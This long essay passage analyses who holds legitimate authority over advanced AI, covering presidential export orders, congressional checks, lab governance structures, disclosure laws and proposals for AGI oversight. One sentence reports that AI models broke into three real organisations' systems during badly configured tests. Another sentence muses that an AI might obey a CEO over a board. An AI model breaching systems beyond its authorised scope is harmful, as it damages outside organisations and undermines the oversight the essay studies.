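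Judges often assess presidential power using Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case about Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the act and weakest when the act went against Congress's will. When Congress had said nothing, the president acted in a "zone of twilight" where his authority was uncertain.

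Which of Jackson's categories the June order falls into depends on whether remote use is an export. If it is, Lutnick acted with Congress's authority, which puts the order in the strongest category. If not, the order falls in the twilight zone or the weakest category. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. In the steel case, Congress's rejection of a seizure power in 1947 counted against Truman. The House vote is weak evidence that Congress opposed what Lutnick did, because the House voted to grant the power over remote use.

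Congress's failure to respond could help the next president. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an order suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long acquiesced in similar settlements. A judge could apply the same reasoning to AI if Congress tolerated several more letters like Lutnick's.

### The reply from politics

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accepted much of this description but were less alarmed by it. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that legislatures and courts are too slow to control a modern government, so legal checks were bound to weaken, and that politics restrains presidents instead. In their account, a president needs popularity, votes for his party and the cooperation of people who distrust him, so he has reasons to prove his good faith, for example by inviting independent review.

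Some events in 2026 support them. Lutnick lifted the controls within 18 days, although no court or statute had forced him to. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers had objected, and Rozenshtein expected a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Yet five weeks before the midterm elections he signed an accord that promised independent auditors, the kind of gesture their theory predicts.

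But the pressure over the export order worked because the order's effects were obvious. Customers lost a product, and companies and researchers had the means to complain. If officials secretly changed whose instructions a classified model followed, no customer would notice. A president also gives up little by supporting the accord, because the auditors will examine the companies and not the government's own use of AI.

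Richard Pildes, another law professor, raised a broader objection in *Law and the President* (2012), a review of their book. He argued that presidents often lose public support when they break the law, so the political check depends partly on the legal one. His argument seems to hold for the June order. Critics repeatedly asked which law allowed it, and their case would have been weaker if export-control law had plainly covered remote use.

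### The midterms as a check

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave voters their first national chance to respond. Trump was not on the ballot, but they could punish his party, and the Democrats won. In early December his AI policy looked much the same. The White House was still working through the voluntary accord, and Trump had earlier ruled out federal regulation of AI. It is too early to judge the elections' effect on policy, because the winners' terms begin on 3 January 2027 and Republicans run the committees until then.

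A House majority brings subpoena power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. If he becomes chairman, as custom suggests, his committee could demand the evidence behind the June order instead of requesting it. Investigators could also ask what Anthropic promised in return for its release.

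Congress's control of funding may be an even better tool. At the July hearing, Kessler defended a request to raise his bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Congress could grant the increase on condition that the bureau sends the committees every "is informed" letter about an AI model, and the evidence behind it, within a few days. Some Republicans might agree. At the same hearing, Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

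A new law on AI will be much harder to pass, because Trump can veto it. The Remote Access Security Act will also lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January unless it has become law by then. Members would then face an awkward choice, because a law that gave the bureau clear power over remote use would make the next order easier to defend in court. They could make that power conditional on published criteria and a deadline for review, which would let the executive act as quickly as it wanted to in June and give Congress some control over how it did so.

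### How the two episodes score

| Test | Export order | Accord and Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Partial: a Senate-confirmed secretary used a 2018 statute that may not cover remote use | Strong for the Force as advisers, weak for the accord, whose terms no legislature approved |
| Information | Weak: a private letter without reasons, and answers to Congress a month later | Mixed: Trump published the accord, but the White House has released few details about the Force |
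| Control | Strong for the president, weak for Congress and the courts | Weak: the companies can ignore the accord, and the Force can only recommend |
| Removal | Strong on paper: Trump can dismiss Lutnick and Kessler | Strong on paper for the officials, none for the companies' executives |

Defenders of the export order could fairly ask for a higher score on authorisation. Congress knew in 2018 that technology would change, so it used broad language and let the bureau act quickly. A delegation that covered only the products legislators had foreseen would be nearly useless. But Congress chose the word "export", and the bureau had told companies for years how it interpreted that word. The bureau then abandoned its interpretation overnight in a private letter, so little of the decision came from the legislators who wrote the statute.

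## Who can remove the head of an AI lab

President Trump could have dismissed Howard Lutnick at any time over the June export order. The heads of the companies that build advanced AI have no such superior. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered, adding that this was one reason he had always called for regulation. Most chief executives are also unelected, but shareholders of an ordinary listed company can replace the board that employs them. At the leading AI companies, founders, a charity and a trust hold most of that power.

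### Who controls the five companies

The table shows how matters stood in late 2026, according to the companies' charters, filings and official agreements.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who receives information | Who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints all of them | The board, the head of the foundation's safety committee, and two state attorneys general on changes in governance | The board, whose members the foundation can replace. The foundation can also halt a model's release |
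| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven, and the founders' special share normally decides the other three | The board, the trustees on some major actions, and investors through public filings | The board, most of whose members the trust can replace |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | The board, and investors through public filings | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
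| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | The board, and investors through public filings | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Shareholders, among whom Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes | The SpaceX board | The board in law, but Musk can replace its members |

Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer manage the company, but their shares carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders cannot replace the board against the founders' wishes.

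Zuckerberg controls Meta with about an eighth of its shares. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but he has used his own votes to defeat them. Musk is chief executive and controlling shareholder of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Its directors could lawfully dismiss him, but he could then vote them out and return.

### The charity above OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and in 2023 the charity's board still governed the business. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and had a financial stake in the business. The other three owned no shares, which was meant to let them put the mission ahead of investors. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion but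 had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Altman was back by 22 November, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. But the company was worth little without its researchers, so the staff and Microsoft could together undo the decision. The directors weakened their position by telling employees almost nothing about their reasons. They had also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. An outside law firm concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal.

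Aschenbrenner took the episode as proof that the labs' special structures fail. In it, OpenAI's staff refused to go along with the people above them. He praised this kind of check in generals, but the staff used it to keep a leader in power. If AI replaced most of those employees, as he expected, the success of a dismissal might depend on whether the AI took its instructions from the board or from the chief executive.

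In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would own about a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The foundation's control comes from special rights rather than from that stake. It appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

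The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to oppose the change, because state law makes them guardians of charitable assets, and they used that position to bargain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that had opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions. The one it values most requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The foundation can also stop the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who heads the foundation's safety committee, attends the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors.

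These powers depend on the foundation acting independently, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the foundation's and the company's boards were virtually identical and that the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a partial remedy, which required at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. The foundation's website names eight directors, including Altman, so six could still sit on both boards. If the company's directors wrongly kept a chief executive in place, most of the people entitled to replace those directors could be the directors themselves.

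The attorneys general are the most democratic part of the arrangement, since both hold elected office. Rob Bonta signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) "on behalf of the People of the State of California". But neither was elected to set policy on AGI, and voters in the other 48 states could not vote for either. They can go to court over a broken promise but cannot appoint or dismiss a director.

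Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued, alleging that its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust. In May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had followed its charitable purpose. Under California law, a charity's own officers and directors, the attorney general and a few people with a specific legal interest may sue to enforce its purpose. Anyone else needs the attorney general's permission.

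Delaware's law on public benefit corporations is just as narrow. Directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people whom the company materially affects, but only shareholders may sue to enforce this duty. At a listed company, those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Residents of a town that lost its water supply to an AI-assisted cyberattack could not sue to enforce the duty, even though the directors had to consider their interests.

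### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it splits the power to choose directors. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Neither share pays its holder anything. Investors who bought on the stock exchange hold Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9%.

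Public investors therefore lose any vote in which the founders are united. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these investors generally cannot affect an election "regardless of how they vote". The largest outside investors, Amazon with 14.6% and Google with 13.4%, hold shares without general votes (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the sale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

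He does not control the founders' share alone. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot reach a majority, the share is divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose that two founders have left, one of the remaining five abstains, and the others split two to two over a candidate whom 60% of Class A votes support. The founders' share would then also divide 60 to 40, and the candidate would win.

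The share expires after most of the founders have left. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. They could not replace all three at once, because the board would by then be divided into groups with staggered three-year terms, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The trust's share has no expiry date.

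NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly, so they would have to work through the board. They could ask the directors they elected to remove him, and could replace any who refused. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so a trustee who disliked a model's release could not stop it.

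Four trustees were in office when the company filed: Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant. Zinner reports that trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. She has no veto, but this gives management early notice of who will join the trust that exists to check it.

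Outsiders have struggled to find out whether shareholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, disclosed that a supermajority of shareholders could amend its powers, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an online forum, argued that the public could not judge the trust's strength without knowing its terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, a popular chief executive might survive a dispute with the trustees, much as Altman survived his with OpenAI's board.

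Fortune (2026) reported on a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School counted only three companies that have given anyone the power to put a mission above investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board has fought its parent company over political activism. Three cases are too few to show whether the arrangement works. At OpenAI and Anthropic, though, the final power to dismiss the head of the lab rests with a small body that chooses its own successors, whereas in a government department the final power to dismiss rests with a president whom voters can replace.

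### What might entitle them to rule

Unelected leaders may still have some right to their positions. The simplest argument for this, based on property and contract, is that a company's internal arrangements are its owners' business, and that a buyer who dislikes Anthropic's share classes can buy something else.

The political theorist David Ciepley argued in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013) that private contracts alone cannot create a corporation. In his account, the state's charter creates a legal person that owns the assets. The charter also prevents shareholders from withdrawing their capital and protects them from the corporation's debts. These rules bind outsiders who signed no contract, and the board's authority over the assets comes from the charter, not the shareholders. He concluded that corporations are neither purely private nor purely public.

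Defenders of private ownership can fairly reply that land titles and marriages also depend on public law, yet nobody treats a landowner or a husband as a public official. This limits Ciepley's argument but not his main practical point that a state may attach conditions to the privileges it grants, as Delaware and California did with OpenAI. But a company can choose which state's conditions to accept. Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla.

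A second argument is that employees can leave. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with its direction, and skilled AI researchers have an unusually wide choice of employers. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson held in *Private Government* (2017) that the freedom to quit no more makes an employer accountable than the freedom to emigrate makes a dictator accountable. She argued that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, and that it is private when those who must obey have no say in how it works. Most American workplaces fit her definition.

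In a reply in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that competition for workers restrains employers more than Anderson thought. He is probably right about AI researchers, whose threat to leave decided who ran OpenAI. He is less persuasive about the contractors who label data for low pay. Neither was writing about people outside the firm, who matter most when a company is building AGI. Those who don't use its products can't put pressure on it by cancelling a subscription.

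Even libertarian theory gives outsiders a claim to compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined that private protection agencies might compete until one dominated a territory. He thought the dominant agency could stop independent people from enforcing their own rights by methods it considered risky, but only if it compensated them for the disadvantage. AI labs have no general arrangement to compensate the people on whom they impose risks. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

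A third argument is that no single executive decides what happens to AI as long as several companies can build comparable models, and that a company that behaves badly may lose business to its competitors. However, some of these competitors have financial ties. Google and Microsoft both bought Anthropic shares in November, although Google builds competing models and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The shares carry no general votes, so this falls short of common control, but both companies profit when Anthropic does well.

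Competition can also weaken a company's self-imposed restraints. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that cited this change and accused the company of accumulating power "in the name of the greater good". The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Anthropic usually answers that stopping alone would leave less careful companies in the lead. That may be correct, but a leader whom competition prevents from stopping has little discretion, and the public gains nothing from having several such leaders.

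The last argument is that these executives obey the law, which elected legislators can change. Obeying the law is part of what separates a company from a usurper, but it gives an executive only as much authority as the law grants, and Congress has written very little law on advanced AI. The companies also help decide how much it writes. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have replaced much state law, and he thought it stronger in some ways than a rival bill and weaker in others. Replying to a critic, Amodei defended the company's record by citing its support for California's disclosure law and for export controls that cost it business. Lobbying is legal and often well informed, but a company that drafts the rules it must obey cannot base its whole claim to authority on obeying them.

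### What the labs hide and what they must disclose

AI companies keep much from the public, including their training data, the abilities of unreleased models and most of their contracts. Some of this secrecy protects security, such as withholding model weights, but much of it protects the business. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they publish, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

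Contracts can silence employees too. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms. Lawsuits sometimes make more information public. Lawyers in the Musk case questioned Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, about a 52-page memo he had written on Altman's conduct. The public learned of it two years after the dismissal.

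California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
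- tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, and the reports to the emergency office are exempt from public-records requests. Californians can therefore learn what a company promised to do, but evidence that it broke its promise may go only to officials, who answer to an elected governor. Voters still learn more than they would about a classified programme.

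New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois legislators followed in 2026 with a measure that adds independent audits.

These laws concentrate on dangerous models. Investors' rights have produced more information than AI regulation about who controls the companies. Securities law made Anthropic publish the details of its share classes so that buyers would know what they were getting. But the law requires disclosure of what matters to an investment, so Anthropic had to explain who elects its directors but not who may change Claude's instructions.

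### Asking the public

The labs have tried to involve ordinary people in decisions about how AI should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decision-making, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tested methods such as small-group video discussions in which AI summarised the areas of agreement, and a procedure for choosing a few statements that fairly represent a divided population. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for now. The teams found that opinions often shifted, sometimes from day to day, and that people without good internet access were hard to reach.

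OpenAI later applied the idea to its own rules. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, comparing their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI chose the questions. Respondents mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and where they did not, the company changed some passages and declined to change others.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution for an AI. The participants, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers left out statements that divided the participants, combined the rest into principles, and trained one model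 on the result and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than the other model and did as well on tests of language and mathematics.

That is good evidence that public involvement need not make a model worse, but the experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the experiment. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

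Gilad Abiri criticised that document mainly over accountability, arguing that Anthropic ignored what it had learned in 2023 when writing it. He also objected that it does not cover some specialised models, including those for military customers, and that it is too comprehensive, because answering so many moral questions in advance leaves the public little to decide. In an earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI*, he had called the underlying problem a "political community deficit", meaning that the values in such a document do not grow out of any community that could recognise them as its own.

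Anthropic could fairly answer that a model needs some values before it can be useful, and that no global public is ready to write them. Adopting the 2023 results would not have made those values democratically legitimate either, because nobody had authorised the 1,000 volunteers to speak for other Americans, let alone for people in other countries. But the company decided whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers, and it could have given up the last of these powers without waiting for a global public.

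From 2009, Facebook, now Meta, let its users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 the company proposed abolishing these votes. About 668,000 people voted and 88% opposed the change, but a binding result required some 300 million voters, so Facebook abolished the votes.

### The labs on the four tests

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and xAI |
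|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Weak: general company law, plus conditions that two elected attorneys general negotiated | Weak: general company law and a charter the company wrote | Weak: general company law and founders' votes |
| Information | Partial: state disclosure laws, and safety reports to a foundation close to the company | Partial: state disclosure laws and detailed filings about who holds the votes | Partial: state disclosure laws and investor filings that cover AI mainly as a business |
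| Control | Weak for the public, stronger for the foundation if it acts independently | Weak for the public and indirect for the trust | Weak for the public, strong for the founders |
| Removal | None for the public, but the foundation can replace the board | None for the public, but the trust can replace most of the board | None for the public or, in practice, for other shareholders |

OpenAI has some claim to a higher score on authorisation, because two elected attorneys general approved its particular structure and won concessions in return. But they were protecting a charity's assets, and had no mandate to decide whether its managers should be allowed to build AGI. If Altman and his colleagues had founded an ordinary company in 2015 instead of a charity, neither attorney general could have demanded a safety committee.

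Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements are better than a founder's permanent majority because they give someone else the power to remove the chief executive. They would be better still if the people with that power had to explain their decisions to outsiders. A foundation director or trustee who failed to act on a warning would face no election, and the public might never learn of the warning.

The score for information is the most likely to improve. Legislators can widen a disclosure law without the company's permission, and they have done so in several states while Congress has been debating. A lab employee who describes a dangerous model to a reporter usually risks her job and a lawsuit, whereas an official who reveals a classified one risks prison.

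## Proposals that would strengthen either claim

The public would learn more about AI labs from wider disclosure, but disclosure would not let anyone outside a lab stop a decision or dismiss the person who made it. Researchers have proposed changes that would go further. Some would give Congress closer control over the government's own use of AI, and one would spread ownership of the companies across the world.

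### A vote before each deployment

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, started from the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. Most of the debate about it concerned which rules Congress should write for military AI. O'Keefe thought Congress should write many of them, but that building and running an AI system involves too many choices for legislators to foresee. He therefore wanted Congress to vote on particular systems as well:

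1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the government functions in which AI is most open to abuse. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and the use of troops inside the country.
2. Congress bans AI from those functions unless a statute allows it. It exempts narrow systems that are unlikely to displace many officials, and it exempts testing and development.
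3. A president who wants to deploy a system sends Congress a detailed proposal, including test results, who may operate the system, for what purposes and which later changes are allowed.
4. The House and Senate vote on an ordinary bill, which they can amend. If it becomes law, it covers that system only, and the ban still applies to every other.

The ban matters more than the vote, because it requires supporters of deployment to win a majority. At present Congress needs a veto-proof majority to stop a system that the president wants to deploy. Under O'Keefe's rule, a system stays off if Congress does nothing. A majority in either chamber could refuse it, and 41 senators could usually block the bill, because ending debate takes 60 votes. This would greatly improve control, but the ban would be hard to enact because it needs a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A president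 might be most willing to sign one that took effect under his successor.

O'Keefe compared the vote to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Confirming only top officials made sense when no single subordinate could do much harm. If one AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of secretary. A hearing could also examine what a statute cannot define, such as how a model tends to behave where the law is unclear. In Böckenförde's terms, each approval would add to the substantive strand of legitimacy.

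His example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to find crimes and recommend prosecutions. It would probably find thousands, and a malicious government could use it against opponents and spare its friends. Defendants rarely win by arguing that prosecutors singled them out. Congress could approve such a system for two years, require automatic reports on whom it investigated, and cancel the approval if officials broke the conditions.

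The proposal would also change what "any lawful use" means in a contract. Mass surveillance of Americans with AI would be unlawful until Congress approved a system for it, so legislators would set a limit that Anthropic tried to impose by contract. Autonomous weapons used abroad would not be affected, because the uses O'Keefe suggests covering are mostly domestic.

For classified systems, O'Keefe proposed a Congressional AI Research Office with cleared staff and secure computers on which members could try prototypes. It would have separate majority and minority staffs, so that each party had experts it trusted. He did not settle how all 535 members would vote on a system that most of them could not discuss. Congress already authorises intelligence spending through a public act with a classified schedule, which members can read in a secure room. An AI system could be authorised in a similar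 way, with a public text that named the agency, the purpose and the limits, and a secret annex that described the technology. That would come close to Dennis Thompson's condition that the public should openly decide what to keep secret. But members may not read the annex. Reportedly, no more than six senators read the full classified assessment of Iraq's weapons before the October 2002 vote on war.

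O'Keefe acknowledged that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, and that giving it this job could cripple the government's ability to act. He replied that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be a disaster, and that early Congresses had decided even the size of soldiers' rations. Two other problems are harder to answer. His proposal exempts testing and development, so a project could build AGI before any vote. It also relies on civil and criminal penalties, citing the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not approved. Prosecutors have apparently never brought a criminal case under that Act, and the president can pardon offenders. The penalties may deter suppliers more effectively, because suppliers expect to be in business under the next president.

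### Oversight inside a central project

If the government did build AGI itself, the people running the project would need overseers long before the system was ready to deploy. Harris and Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how such a project might work. They worried that a political appointee with a four-year term, who happened to be in charge, could hold more power than any leader in history. They suggested borrowing from the nuclear chain of command:

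- Planners would decide in advance which decisions a small team may take at once and which must go to someone with more democratic accountability.
- Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and some technical check, perhaps codes or keys, would validate the instructions given to the most dangerous models.
- Nobody could use a highly persuasive model alone.
- Overseers would talk directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems. Harris and Harris had heard from dozens of people that some labs filter what the government learns through their policy teams.

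The nuclear model constrains subordinates better than it constrains the president. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent. Codes and two-person rules confirm that the order came from the president and prevent anyone else from launching. Similar rules for AGI would guard against a rogue manager but would not protect voters from a rogue president. Harris and Harris want the project to answer to elected representatives, but leave the project's designers to work out how.

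Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, and concede that Congress gives up some of its power by granting it. This funding would weaken the yearly budget vote that opponents could use to stop the project. Harris and Harris also expect the project to cost well over $300 billion a year, with much of the money coming from private investors who would share in the profits, so Congress would control only part of the budget. They think the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, should supervise the project, while AI labs probably do the daily work.

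Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed that Congress create a civilian oversight board of technical experts with the power to stop the project. Appointments might follow the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations and has five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party.

Any staff member could halt a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and only the board could make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. Before starting to train a model, using it internally or connecting it to more systems, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board would have to approve by a supermajority. With a two-thirds threshold,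 a five-member board would need four votes, so two members from the minority party could stop the project.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could examine the project from outside the executive branch. The defence department's inspector general, within the executive branch, would report to Congress twice a year, and the public would see an unclassified version. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that either office had the expertise and suggested a special inspector general. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, senior executive officials and the project's own auditors, but not to Congress. Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a stronger right to information.

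The board's independence is also doubtful because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss members who voted against him. Hastings-Woodhouse used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as another model, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that January without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Congress could reduce the damage by forbidding the project to pass a checkpoint without a full board. A president who dismissed members would then have to wait for the Senate to confirm their successors.

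The main drawback is delay. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so the rules would probably force long pauses. Anyone who thinks the country must reach AGI before China will find that unacceptable. The board would also, as far as possible, judge only technical safety, not how the government uses the system, so it could properly approve a model that obeyed a president perfectly, whatever he intended to do with it.

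### Shares for buyers abroad

These designs give nothing to people abroad who would live with the effects of an American AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more companies develop AGI under rules written by the host government, with shares open to investors around the world, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. In a preface to a later version, Bostrom called this "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold the idea with great conviction.

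The host government could still block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise credible, the company might put data centres in several countries. Bostrom also imagines giving a group of countries one cryptographic key each, so that two-thirds of them could shut the data centres down. This is the only proposal here that would give foreign governments real control.

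Bostrom compares his model with a US national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that gave them an equal say and excluded the other 95.8% would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which makes his model more equal by this measure.

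The result reverses if we measure the share of influence held by the most influential 1% of the world's people. In the national project, that share would be about 24%, because each American would have the same amount of influence. By Bostrom's own figures, the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and shares are more concentrated than wealth overall. His model therefore includes more people than the national project but gives more power to those at the top.

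Anthropic's founders already outvote all its public shareholders, and votes could be more concentrated still. Bostrom suggests, for illustration, that Class A shares might carry one vote, Class B ten and Class C a thousand, with Class C going to founders and other "key parties". If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have 91% of the votes.

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. The question is fair, since a Nigerian has no vote for an American president. He suggests that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them. Shareholder votes cast by a fund that answers to an elected parliament, such as Norway's, would have some democratic authority, unlike those cast by a fund that an absolute monarch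 controls. Either fund's number of votes would depend on its country's savings rather than its population.

Bostrom also compares his model with two kinds of international project. A project like CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run jointly, might be fairer, but it would be slow to set up and need huge public funding, and its secrets would be hard to keep with staff from all over the world. Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a satellite network, is closer to his model. Its member countries voted roughly according to their investment and use, though each country had a single vote in one of its bodies. He prefers to include private investors because they would resist a government that tried to seize the company.

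Forethought favours Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving one project a monopoly while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The paper is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which comes from a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to pursue.

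Bostrom's protection against seizure would weaken democratic control. He wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but the same shares would give them a reason to oppose strict safety rules. Trump's reported stake in Nvidia is a real example of this conflict. Bostrom also mentions that a company could list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise disclosure, but this would remove one of the main advantages of selling shares to the public.

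### When nobody can refuse an order

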